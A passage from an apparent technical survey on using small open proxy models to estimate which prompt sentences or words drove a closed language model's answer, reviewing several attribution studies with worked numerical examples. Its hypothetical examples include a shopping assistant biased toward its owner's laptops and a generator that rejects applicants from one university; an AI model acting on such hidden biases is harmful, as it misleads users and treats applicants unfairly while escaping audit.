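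A small proxy is most likely to overstate a source's importance on topics that are neither very common nor very obscure, where a large generator can often answer without the document and the proxy can't. Both models recall the facts on very common topics, and neither does on very obscure ones. References are unusually hard to recall, however, so the same curve may not apply to dates or names.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) measured how well 31 open models recalled simpler facts with no document in the prompt, the same condition as a leave-one-out test that has removed the only relevant source. Across six kinds of fact, accuracy in the Qwen3-Base family of base models rose from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion. Accuracy also varied widely with the kind of fact. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals and official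 languages, but the older GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters never recalled who wrote a book. With a small proxy of that kind, a sentence that names a capital might correctly get a low score, while one that names a book's author would get a high score even if the generator knew the author without the source.

The main experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether models answer from memory or from context. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Across all 31 models, larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. For questions about book authors and company founders, the correlation was 0.81.

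These experiments add a false statement, whereas attribution usually deletes a true one, but in both cases the document competes with what the model has memorised. If the recorded answer is "Warsaw", the false statement should get a negative score. In a model that mostly keeps to the memorised answer, the statement might lower the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.95 to 0.85, for a score of −0.11. In a model that mostly repeats the document, the probability might fall to 0.01, for a score of −4.55. Models that weigh documents differently will therefore give different scores for the same transcript, even if they have all memorised the fact.

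### Missing capabilities

A proxy may also lack a skill the answer required. For example, a report might give a museum's attendance as 40,000 one year and 50,000 the next, and the generator might answer "25%" when asked for the increase. Deleting the sentence with the figures might lower the generator's probability of "25%" from 0.95 to 0.01, which is a score of 4.55. A proxy that can't do the calculation might give the answer a probability of 0.02 with the figures and 0.01 without them, which is a score of only 0.69. A different sentence that contains "25%" could then score higher than the one the generator used, because copying a number is much easier than computing one.

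The problem is smaller if the response includes the working. Once the recorded text reads "an increase of 10,000 on 40,000, or", even a weak model can give "25%" a high probability. The sentence with the figures is credited earlier, when the proxy scores "10,000" and "40,000". But many services withhold the reasoning and return only the result, so the proxy has to get from the figures to "25%" in one step.

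### Different post-training

After initial training on large amounts of text, developers train a model further to follow instructions, hold conversations and refuse some requests. This post-training gives each model habits of style, which mostly cancel in the scores, but it also affects how the model treats documents, and that effect doesn't cancel.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same size. On average over the six kinds of fact, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and by 5 points in the reasoning version of Mistral's Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models. Individual comparisons varied far more. For book authors, the share fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the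 same size. A base model can therefore be a poor proxy for its post-trained version. The experiment used plain prompts without chat templates and limited answers to ten tokens. People don't normally use instruction-tuned or reasoning models this way, so the figures might be different in ordinary use.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more. With the standard question, the post-trained Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country, the model gave it 95% of the time. So a proxy and a generator that treat documents alike under one wording may not do so under another.

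*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) provides some evidence on closed models as well. The study asked three closed and two open models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a false statement. When the statement stood alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the conversation already contained the model's earlier answer, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In the same set-up, the open model Llama 4 Maverick repeated the false statement 84.6% of the time for the least-viewed third of the Wikipedia subjects and 53.8% for the most-viewed third.

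The models differed most in a smaller test of instructions. All five repeated the document's false statement almost every time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they repeated it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A proxy chosen because it matched the generator under the first instruction could therefore behave very differently from it under the second. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who warns that the plausibility of the false statements can distort such results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the models differ widely.

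### Biases and context that the proxy lacks

A bias the generator learned in training is part of its parameters, so it isn't a source and can't receive a score, but it can change the sources' scores. For example, a shopping assistant trained to favour its owner's laptops might recommend one of them when given a prompt containing reviews of several laptops. Deleting the favourable review of that laptop might lower the generator's probability of the recommendation only from 0.95 to 0.85, a score of 0.11. For an unbiased proxy, the probability might fall from 0.60 to 0.10, a score of 1.79. An analyst using the proxy's score would conclude that the review explains the recommendation, when the generator would probably have made it without the review.

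A bias triggered by something in the prompt produces the opposite error. Suppose a generator has learned to reject applicants from a certain university. Deleting the university's name from an application might lower the probability of "reject" from 0.90 to 0.30, a score of 1.10. With an unbiased proxy, the same deletion might lower the probability only from 0.55 to 0.54, a score of 0.02, and the analyst would miss the bias. Using attribution to look for bias in a closed model therefore depends on the proxy having the same bias.

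An unusually low proxy probability for the recorded text can have causes other than the bias. Averaged over the generator's outputs, the proxy's negative log-probability with the full context equals the generator's own unpredictability plus the divergence between the models. The analyst sees only the sum, and a harmless difference in style also raises the divergence.

Hidden context, such as a system prompt or removed reasoning, causes a gap even if the proxy has the generator's exact parameters. With H for the hidden text, the generator's score is

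log p(R | C, H) − log p(R | C without i, H)

and the proxy's score is the same expression without H. If H repeats the date in source i, the generator's probability barely falls when someone deletes the source, while the proxy's collapses. The numbers could be exactly those of the memorised date, and the scores alone couldn't show whether the generator got the date from its training or from text the analyst never received.

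A hidden request for a formal tone would mostly cancel out of the score, because it affects the wording in much the same way with or without the source. A hidden instruction to prefer the most recent document would change the score. Suppose two documents disagree and the answer follows the newer one, which has the line "Updated March 2026" at the top. Deleting that line might lower the generator's probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.50, which gives the line a score of ln(0.95/0.50) ≈ 0.64. A proxy without the instruction might assign the answer a probability of 0.50 with or without the line, which gives the line a score of zero.

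## Experiments in which both models are open

When the generator is open, researchers can compute the correct scores and measure how far a proxy's scores are from them, which outsiders can't do with a closed generator. The generator writes a response, and the researchers compute a leave-one-out score for each source on both models, using the same response and the same deletions. The generator's scores are the reference, so nobody has to judge which sources are relevant.

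Two studies compared small models with larger ones from the same family. One found that the models largely agreed on which sentences mattered for an answer, while the other found that they mostly disagreed on which words mattered for a classification.

### Question answering with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

In AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues used proxies to save computation, since a pass through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about a ninth as much computation as a pass through one with 70 billion. They wanted to reproduce the scores of two large models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The Llama proxies had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen proxies had 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 32 billion.

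The large models answered questions from three datasets, with the relevant text in the prompt:

| Dataset | Context | Examples | Average number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A Wikipedia article | 1,000 | 50 sentences |
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs from several Wikipedia pages, some irrelevant | 1,000 | 41 sentences |
| QASPER | A research paper on language processing | 998 | 38 paragraphs |

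The team tested whether the proxies found the few sources that mattered most to the large model. They identified these sources by applying an outlier test to the large model's own scores. The test subtracts the mean from the highest score and divides by the standard deviation. If the result exceeds a critical value, the source counts as an outlier, and they remove it and repeat the test on the rest. With 41 sources, the highest score has to be about three standard deviations above the mean to count as the first outlier.

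They then measured how high the proxy ranked these outliers, using mean average precision. For example, suppose a context has two outliers, and the proxy ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first rank, because the top source is an outlier, and 0.5 at the fourth, because two of the top four are. The average precision for this context is 0.75, and mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all contexts. A proxy that always ranked the outliers above all other sources would score 1.

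On HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. Even the 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The 8B model's ten highest-ranked sources included 85% of the outliers, whereas ten random sources would include about 24%. Some of the remaining outliers ranked much lower. Liu and colleagues report that proxies found only 90% of the outliers even when they kept half of all the sources. The trade-off between compute and accuracy was nearly the same with Qwen 2.5 72B as the large model.

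The correlations are high partly because few sentences are important. Suppose that, of 41 sentences, two score 5 and 4 on the generator, and 4 and 5 on the proxy. The other 39 scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two models' scores for them are unrelated. The correlation is still 0.96, although the models disagree on which sentence matters most. A correlation of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that the proxy finds the same few important sentences, but weak evidence about their order or about the less important sentences.

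Leave-one-out scores can also be misleading when several sources contain the same fact, in which case agreement with them doesn't help. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before computing any scores.

Each of these proxies had the same architecture and initial training data as the large model it stood in for. An analyst studying a closed model may have no such proxy. The team therefore also tried Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as proxies for the large Llama model, and Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as proxies for the large Qwen model. They report that the method still worked but lost some accuracy. These tests are the closest in the study to explaining a closed model, although all the models were still open, instruction-tuned and from the same period.

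### A closer match to human annotation

HotpotQA includes human annotations of the text that supports each answer, so Liu and colleagues could also compare the scores with those annotations. The approximate scores matched the annotations better than they matched the large model's own scores. A combination of their approximations ran about 300 times faster than exact scoring and lost only 10% in mean average precision against the annotations. Besides using the proxy, this combination scored paragraphs before sentences, so the 10% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy.

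One possible explanation is the memorised-date problem. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and a 70-billion-parameter model has probably memorised some of the answers that a small proxy has to get from the text. In those cases the proxy agrees with the annotator because it relies on the text more than the generator does. The study didn't test this explanation, but the result is still a reason not to treat agreement with human annotators as evidence that a proxy's scores hold for the generator.

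### Classification with Llama 2

The main contrary evidence comes from Rai, Kothari and colleagues' *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025). They asked whether a company that has checked a large model's behaviour can replace it with a smaller one from the same family and assume that the smaller model relies on the same words. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained independently on the same text.

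The team fine-tuned each model for two tasks. In natural language inference, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was only moderately lower for smaller models, falling from 91.1% for the largest to 85.5% for the smallest on inference, and from 92.3% to 89.0% on paraphrases.

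For each input, they found the three most influential words according to LIME and according to SHAP, which estimates a word's average effect over many combinations of the other words. They compared two models' choices with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words in both sets divided by the number of words in either. With three words per model, it is 0.2 if the models share one word, 0.5 if they share two and 1 if they share all three. The averages over the test set were:

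| Models | Inference, LIME | Inference, SHAP | Paraphrase, LIME | Paraphrase, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 0.205 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.193 | 0.344 | 0.177 | 0.261 |
| 13B and 7B | 0.180 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.317 |

Two models therefore typically shared about one of the three words LIME picked for each. The inputs averaged about 25 tokens, and two random choices of three words from 25 would score about 0.075, so even the lowest scores are more than twice chance. *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (2025) also found above-chance overlap between the tokens that small open models marked as important. Still, someone who used Llama-2 7B to find the three words that mattered most to Llama-2 70B would usually get at least one wrong and often two.

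Rai and colleagues varied the number of top-ranked words they compared from one to five, and the overlap stayed low throughout. A top-three list can be arbitrary when several words are nearly tied for third place. Near-ties could explain the low agreement on the single most important word only if first place were often close too.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement in the Llama-2 study comes from the attribution methods. On the inference task, the overlap between the 70B and 13B models was 0.205 with LIME and 0.574 with SHAP on the same inputs. In an additional test with BERT, an older family of language models, LIME instead gave the higher overlap in seven of eight comparisons. In the most extreme case, the largest and smallest BERT models had an overlap on paraphrases of 0.51 with LIME, which would suggest that they agree fairly well, and 0.08 with SHAP, which would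 suggest that they agree no better than chance.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are known to be unstable. They ran each test three times and found almost no variation in the averages, but a stable average doesn't mean that each explanation is stable. If LIME picked partly different words for the same model on every run, the average overlap could still be 0.2 each time. A more informative check, which the study doesn't report, would compare two independent explanations of the same model. If those overlapped by only 0.3, an overlap of 0.2 between different models would be close to the best possible result.

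The size of the sources also affects the overlap. In a short sentence, several words often carry the same information. For the pair "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "The man is asleep", one model may score "asleep", "playing" and "stage" highest, and another "asleep", "guitar" and "man". The overlap is only 0.2, even though both models have detected the same contradiction. If the sources were whole sentences in a long document, "playing" and "guitar" would be covered by a single score, and this difference would disappear. A proxy from another family can also score words differently because it uses a different tokeniser. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, found that the word "Sentence" got a lower score in a model that split it into two tokens than in models that kept it whole. This can't have affected the Llama-2 comparison,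 since those models share a tokeniser.

The three question-answering datasets also suit proxies well. In HotpotQA, a few sentences contain the answer and most of the rest are irrelevant, so two models that can both read the text will tend to pick the same ones. For SQuAD 2.0, Liu and colleagues kept only questions that the article can answer. By contrast, Rai and colleagues point out that in paraphrase identification the evidence is spread over the meaning of both questions, while in inference a few words such as negations often decide the label. If spread-out evidence lowers agreement, the overlap should be lower for paraphrases than for inference, and it was in all six comparisons. This is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in other ways, including the number of labels.

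Separate fine-tuning may have made the Llama-2 models less alike. Each learned the tasks from hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs, and different cues can lead to the same correct label. One model might learn to rely on negations and another on words that the two sentences share, with similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, used general-purpose models without further training. The experiment by Trinh and colleagues described earlier, in which fine-tuning substantially changed a model's rankings of passages, also suggests that it matters whether the models were fine-tuned.

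Even so, word-level scores, LIME and separate fine-tuning don't fully explain the conflict. Chlenski and colleagues deleted whole sentences and didn't fine-tune their models, yet they found much weaker agreement on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The scores of Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B had a squared correlation of 0.56, and the median for pairs of open models was 0.40. The HotpotQA correlation of 0.94 is 0.88 when squared, even though those models differ much more in size. The task probably explains much of the difference. A BoolQ prompt had about eight deletable pieces on average, and the answer "yes" doesn't repeat anything from the passage, whereas a name or date in a HotpotQA answer often appears in a particular sentence.

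### Different top words, similar predictions

Two models can also look similar or different depending on the measure. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used LIME and a version of SHAP, and their large models included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They fitted a linear surrogate to a small proxy model's responses to 1,000 altered inputs, then tested how well it predicted the large model's responses. The surrogates fitted to proxies were over 90% as accurate as those fitted to the large models themselves. This figure covers all the large models in the study, some of them closed.

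The average above 90% is partly a result of screening. The team discarded inputs for which the two models gave different answers. They also rejected a proxy for a task unless a statistical test on up to 50 inputs showed that it reached at least 90% of the large model's accuracy. The screening is still useful in practice because it tests the explanations directly instead of relying only on matching answers, but it requires many queries to the large model.

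A proxy can be accurate on this measure even if it shares few top words with the model it stands in for. Suppose the evidence is spread almost evenly over 20 words, and each model's surrogate gives every word a coefficient between 0.9 and 1.1. The three highest coefficients could belong to different words in the two models, but the surrogates would still respond almost identically to random deletions, with a correlation above 0.99. A user could rely on such a proxy to learn how the output changes when text is removed, but not to identify the three most important words.

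### Attribution to training data

A related problem is to find which training examples, rather than which parts of the prompt, influenced a model's output. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained proxies on the same data as a target model and used them to score the training examples. They retrained the target on 50 random subsets of the data and checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each subset predicted the retrained model's output. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the rank correlation between the summed scores and the outputs was 0.32 with a proxy of the same design and 0.21 with a miniature version that had 1.5% of the parameters. It was only 0.10 with ResNet-18, which is larger than the target and has a different structure, and 0.05 with a simple network of another type. For the language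 model GPT-2, the smaller DistilGPT2 did almost as well as GPT-2 itself, with 0.165 compared with 0.169. Similarity of design thus mattered more than size, although *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that the agreement between small and large models can break down when the proxy is very small. Zhang and colleagues also trained proxies to imitate the target's output probabilities, which made the outputs more similar but hardly improved the attribution scores.

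This is only indirect evidence about attribution to a prompt. Retraining a model without an example has a different effect from deleting a sentence from its input, and the scores came from gradients instead of deletions. The proxies also learned from the target's training data, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. The test averages over many retrained copies of the target, and Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the scores hold for one particular trained model, which is what someone explaining a transcript needs to know. The largest drops occurred between different kinds of network. A proxy and a generator from different companies may be more alike in design than ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 but far less alike in training.

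## Experiments in which the explained model is closed

Outsiders usually have no scores from a closed generator to compare with a proxy's scores. One-word answers are the exception. Chlenski and colleagues used them in *Surrogate Fidelity* to test how well open models' attributions predict those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### Reading an attribution through an API

The method asks a true-or-false question and uses only the first token of the answer. The API's list of the most likely tokens at that position normally includes both "true" and "false". By the softmax formula, the log-probability of a token t is its logit minus a constant:

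log P(t) = logit(t) − C

C is the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary, so an outsider can't calculate it from a short list of tokens. But C is the same for every token at that position, and subtraction removes it:

ℓ = log P("true") − log P("false") = logit("true") − logit("false")

In the weather example, "grey" and "overcast" had logits of 3 and 2, which differ by 1, and log 0.73 − log 0.27 is also about 1. The quantity ℓ is the log-odds of "true" against "false", so it is positive if the model gives "true" the higher probability and negative if "false" is more probable.

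To score a sentence, the analyst deletes it, asks the question again and takes the difference:

Δℓ(i) = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without i)

Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.06 with the full passage, so ℓ is 2.71. When one sentence is removed, the probabilities become 0.30 and 0.60, and ℓ is −0.69. The sentence's score is the difference, 3.40, so it pushed the model towards "true". Models differ in how they write the label, so the team added up the probabilities of nine variants of each label, such as "True", "TRUE" and "true" with a leading space.

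Log-odds are more sensitive than log-probabilities when a model is nearly certain. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "true" from 0.9999 to 0.99, and "false" has the remaining probability in both cases, the log-probability of "true" falls by only 0.01 but the log-odds fall by 4.6. The leave-one-out score from the earlier sections would make that sentence look irrelevant.

### The models and benchmarks

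The study compared eleven models in all 55 possible pairs:

| Family | Models |
|---|---|
| Llama | 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B, 4 Maverick |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B |
| GPT | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash Lite |

The team works at Meta, which develops Llama. It ran the four Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B on its own hardware and reached the other six models through APIs. Its "open-to-closed" results cover the 30 pairs that combine one of the five locally run models with one of the six API models. Three of those six are Llama models with public parameters, so only half of the 30 pairs have a generator that outsiders can't inspect.

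The study left out Claude and GPT-5 because their log-probabilities were unavailable. It also took each label from the first token the model generated, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning before answering, which many current models do. Someone could repeat the measurements on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning off.

Most of the results come from BoolQ, with 3,270 prompts that each contain a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. The team deleted 27,516 segments from these prompts, one at a time, including the questions and the sentences of the system prompt and passages. It also used three other benchmarks. In WinoGrande, the task is to choose which of two options fits a blank in a sentence. ANLI tests natural language inference in three rounds of increasing difficulty, with examples people wrote to fool strong models. RACE has reading-comprehension questions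 with four possible answers.

For BoolQ and WinoGrande, the team measured agreement with the squared correlation, r², which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other model's values accounts for. Doubling all of one model's values therefore doesn't change r². ANLI and RACE have more than two labels, so each prompt has several log-odds. For these, the team used the RV coefficient, which extends r² to several values at once, but the sizes of the two measures aren't comparable.

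### Prediction and attribution agreement

Chlenski and colleagues report these medians:

| Benchmark | Prediction, all pairs | Attribution, all pairs | Prediction, open to closed | Attribution, open to closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, single words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.531 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.239 |
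| ANLI, round 2 | 0.443 | 0.265 | 0.410 | 0.203 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.751 | 0.314 |

An r² of 0.404 (a correlation of 0.64) means that a typical open proxy leaves about 60% of the variation in a hosted model's sentence scores unexplained.

Choosing a proxy from the generator's own family helped only a little. On BoolQ sentences, the median attribution agreement was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them. A larger proxy may help more. Pairs of hosted models had a median of 0.521, and nine of those 15 pairs combine a large Llama model with a GPT or Gemini model, though the study doesn't report a separate median for those nine. Anyone with enough hardware could use such a Llama model as a proxy, so 0.404 may be somewhat pessimistic.

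Agreement was much lower for single words than for sentences. The drop was just as large between open models, which gave identical results on every run, so random noise can't explain it. Overlap between neighbouring words, as with "playing" and "guitar" in the earlier example, probably contributes. The result is consistent with the small overlap in top words that Rai and colleagues found for Llama-2.

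Agreement was also low when the team rewrote the instructions instead of deleting text. On 400 questions from the third ANLI round, they replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds changed. An optimisation program had produced the alternatives for GPT-4.1. The mean r² between two models' changes was 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions had an r² of 0.840 under the new prompts, reached only 0.095 for the changes. This is discouraging for anyone using a proxy to find out how a system prompt affected a closed model's answers.

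The ANLI figures are less reliable than the BoolQ figures because more label scores were missing. The APIs returned only 19 tokens, so when a model gave one label nearly all the probability, another label could be missing from the list. On BoolQ, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the hosted models' label scores were missing, and the team left out the affected segments. On ANLI, between 13.5% and 51.0% were missing, and the team filled the gaps with a value just below the lowest one observed.

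That substitution can badly distort the results. When the team tried something similar on BoolQ, agreement between the open and closed models' attributions fell from 0.404 to 0.165. The invented values affected only 8.5% of GPT-4o's segments but accounted for 70% of the variance in its scores. Leaving segments out also skews the results, because it removes the cases in which the closed model is most certain.

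### Chance and noise

Two models' scores can agree even if neither score depends on what a particular sentence says. For example, deleting the question tends to move any model away from the answer it gave. To measure this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among segments with the same role and position, the same correct answer and the same pair of answers from the two models. After shuffling, a question usually had a different question's score. The median r² fell from 0.451 to 0.175.

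Nearly all of this chance agreement came from the question segments. For passage sentences alone, agreement after shuffling was 0.017, while the observed median was 0.404 over all pairs and 0.365 for open-to-closed pairs. The 0.365 median is probably the best single estimate of how well an open proxy's scores match a hosted model's scores for the evidence in a document.

Noise in the closed models also limits the measured agreement. The team ran every model five times on all the BoolQ segments. The correlation between two runs of the same model was 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. If the noise in each model is independent, r² between the two can't exceed the product of these numbers, 0.913, which was the lowest ceiling for any pair. The ceiling for an open proxy and GPT-4o is 0.953, since the open models have no noise. Correcting every pair for noise raised the median only from 0.451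 to 0.455, so the models do respond differently to deletions.

The repeated runs also showed that the hosted models had changed. Gemini returned the same values in all five runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with the scores from about two months earlier. An analyst who checks a proxy against a closed model may therefore be checking it against a slightly different version from the one that wrote the transcript.

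### Agreement on answers and on reasons

In their abstract, Chlenski and colleagues conclude that "models that agree on what the answer is often disagree on why". Prediction agreement was indeed higher than attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons across the benchmarks. But the two numbers measure different things, and most of the gap on BoolQ disappears when the correct answer is the same for all the questions:

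| BoolQ questions | Prediction, all pairs | Attribution, all pairs | Pairs with higher prediction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Suppose, for example, that two models both have average log-odds of +5 on questions whose answer is "true" and −5 on an equal number whose answer is "false". Each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 3, and the variation in one model is unrelated to that in the other. Over all the questions, r² between the two models' log-odds is (25/34)² = 0.54, because both models can tell true from false. Among the "true" questions alone, r² is zero. In attribution scores, the +5 or −5 cancels,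 as explained earlier, so it can't raise the agreement.

When the comparison is restricted to questions that both models answer correctly, the predictions vary only in how confident each model is in the shared answer, and the models agree very little on that. Attribution agreement, however, rises. Two models that both understood the passage are more likely to have relied on the same sentence, but part of the increase probably occurs because deleting the question moves both models' predictions in the same direction when they give the same answer.

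The figures therefore don't show that models agree more about answers than about reasons, but they do show considerable disagreement about reasons. Even on questions that both models got right, attribution agreement between open and closed models was 0.533 for "true" and 0.489 for "false", which leaves about half the variation unexplained.

The breakdown also casts doubt on a claim by Chlenski and colleagues. In the version of the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, they call agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring an explanation. Among the questions both models answered correctly, attribution agreement was over 0.5 even though prediction agreement was only about 0.2.

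Prediction agreement can still help in choosing a proxy. Across the 55 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with attribution agreement, so the models that best matched a closed model's predictions also tended to best match its attributions. Some of this correlation comes from the ten pairs that include Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which agreed poorly with every other model.

### Qwen 2.5 14B as a proxy for GPT-4o

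Someone explaining a single transcript needs to know whether the proxy is right in that case, which a median over thousands of questions doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that an analyst could compute from the proxy alone. For each passage sentence, they took Δℓ and reversed its sign if the proxy had answered "false", so that a positive value always means the sentence supports the proxy's answer. The highest value is the proxy's "support" for that prompt, and it is high if the answer depends strongly on one sentence.

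Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence on 82% of the BoolQ prompts in the top third by Qwen's support, and on 47% of the rest. A sentence chosen at random would match on 29% of the prompts in the top third.

The simple rule of choosing the sentence that shares the most content words with the question also did quite well, finding GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time on the same third. The proxy beat this rule, which uses no model, by 19 percentage points. The proxy also predicted how much each sentence mattered. After the team removed differences between prompts, the sizes of Qwen's scores accounted for 61% of the variation in the sizes of GPT-4o's scores, compared with 26% for the number of shared words.

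The pattern was the same for the other hosted models. Qwen had the same top sentence as each of the six on 76% to 86% of the high-support prompts and on 43% to 53% of the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B as the proxy, the ranges were 70% to 84% and 42% to 48%. The hosted models didn't agree with one another any better, with a median match of 78% on Qwen's high-support prompts and 49% on the others, so the low agreement on the remaining prompts is not just a weakness of small open models.

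The proxy's confidence, the size of ℓ, did not help identify the prompts with a good match. With Qwen as the proxy, the median match over the six hosted models was 57% on the prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the rest. High confidence did not go with a better match for any of the twelve combinations of proxy and hosted model, because a model can be confident without relying on any particular sentence. If four sentences all imply the same answer, ℓ may be 10 while deleting any one of them changes it by only 0.3. Another question may have an ℓ of 4 that depends entirely on one sentence. Qwen's confidence and support had a rank correlation of −0.29. The hosted model's own confidence was slightly more useful, with a median match of 66% on the most confident third of prompts and 58% on the rest.

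The proxy answered "true" to 82% to 86% of the questions in the top third by support. For "true" answers, Qwen's match with the hosted models was 80% to 90% with high support and 40% to 56% without it. For "false" answers, it was 53% to 68% with high support and 44% to 52% without it. A passage usually states a true claim in one sentence, but a claim may be false because of something the passage doesn't say. Deleting sentences one by one can't attribute an answer to an omission.

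The proxy was also a poor guide to the hosted models' mistakes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two had the same top sentence on only 40% to 49% of the high-support prompts, compared with 66% to 80% when Qwen made the same mistake. A proxy is therefore least reliable for mistakes it doesn't share, which are often the outputs that most need explaining. Comparing the two models' answers is a useful check for an individual prompt, although matching answers don't guarantee matching scores.

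No one appears to have independently replicated this work or published a reply to it as of October 2026, though the team has released its code and results. According to the paper, a language model wrote most of the two appendices that contain the noise estimates and the GPT-4o case, and the team checked and edited them.

### Comparison with the same-family results

The results for question answering within the Llama family were much better. The HotpotQA correlations were 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.88 for the 1B model. Squared, these are 0.88 and 0.77, compared with 0.404 for open-to-closed pairs on BoolQ.

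Being in the same model family can't account for much of this difference, since it raised the median on BoolQ by only 0.05. How concentrated the evidence is seems to matter more. For Qwen and GPT-4o, with the same benchmark and method, r² on passage sentences was 0.57 on the high-support prompts and 0.14 on the rest. It reached 0.68 on the one-ninth of prompts with the highest support. HotpotQA probably resembles those prompts, because its answers usually come from a few sentences.

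The scoring method may explain some of the remaining gap. The HotpotQA scores measure changes in the log-probability of the recorded answer, so deletions that leave the model nearly certain of that answer have little effect on them. The BoolQ scores do reflect the changes in certainty that these deletions cause, and the models' low agreement on how certain they are suggests that such changes are hard to predict from a proxy. Nobody has reported both kinds of score for the same answers from a closed model, so it's unclear how much of the gap the scoring method explains.

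### Deleting examples from GPT-4o's prompts

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, in which Liu and colleagues fitted linear surrogates to small proxy models, reports more encouraging results for GPT-4o, although on a less demanding test. On six datasets, surrogates fitted to GPT-4o itself predicted its answers to altered inputs with 78.4% to 97.7% accuracy. Surrogates fitted to a proxy, Qwen 2.5 7B, were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate.

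These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If GPT-4o kept its original answer on 80% of the altered inputs, a surrogate that always predicted the original answer would be 80% accurate.

The team's two practical tests avoid this problem because they include random deletion as a baseline. The team also had GPT-4o answer again after the deletions, so the tests measure dependence on the closed model itself. In the first test, the sources were worked examples placed in the prompt before the question. The team deleted the lowest-scoring examples for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. On the physical commonsense questions of the PIQA benchmark, for instance, the team could delete 54.3% of the examples at random, 64.5% using a Qwen proxy's scores, and 69.2% using GPT-4o's own scores.

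Liu and colleagues report that the proxies achieved 91.3% of the result obtained with GPT-4o's own scores, averaged over eight tasks. But random deletion also achieves a large part of that result. The proxies' improvement over random deletion was about two thirds of the improvement obtained with GPT-4o's own scores, with a range from 51% to 86%.

In the second test, the team added harmful examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative score. The proxies did almost as well as GPT-4o's own scores:

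| Deletion method | SST-2 | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Proxy's scores | 94.0% | 93.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o's own scores | 94.2% | 93.7% | 91.5% |

Harmful examples are a favourable case for a proxy because they are likely to mislead many models in the same way. The task also requires only the sign of each score. The first test depended on the order of the examples, and the proxies lost about a third of the benefit in that test.

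## What a separate model's attention says about the generator's attention

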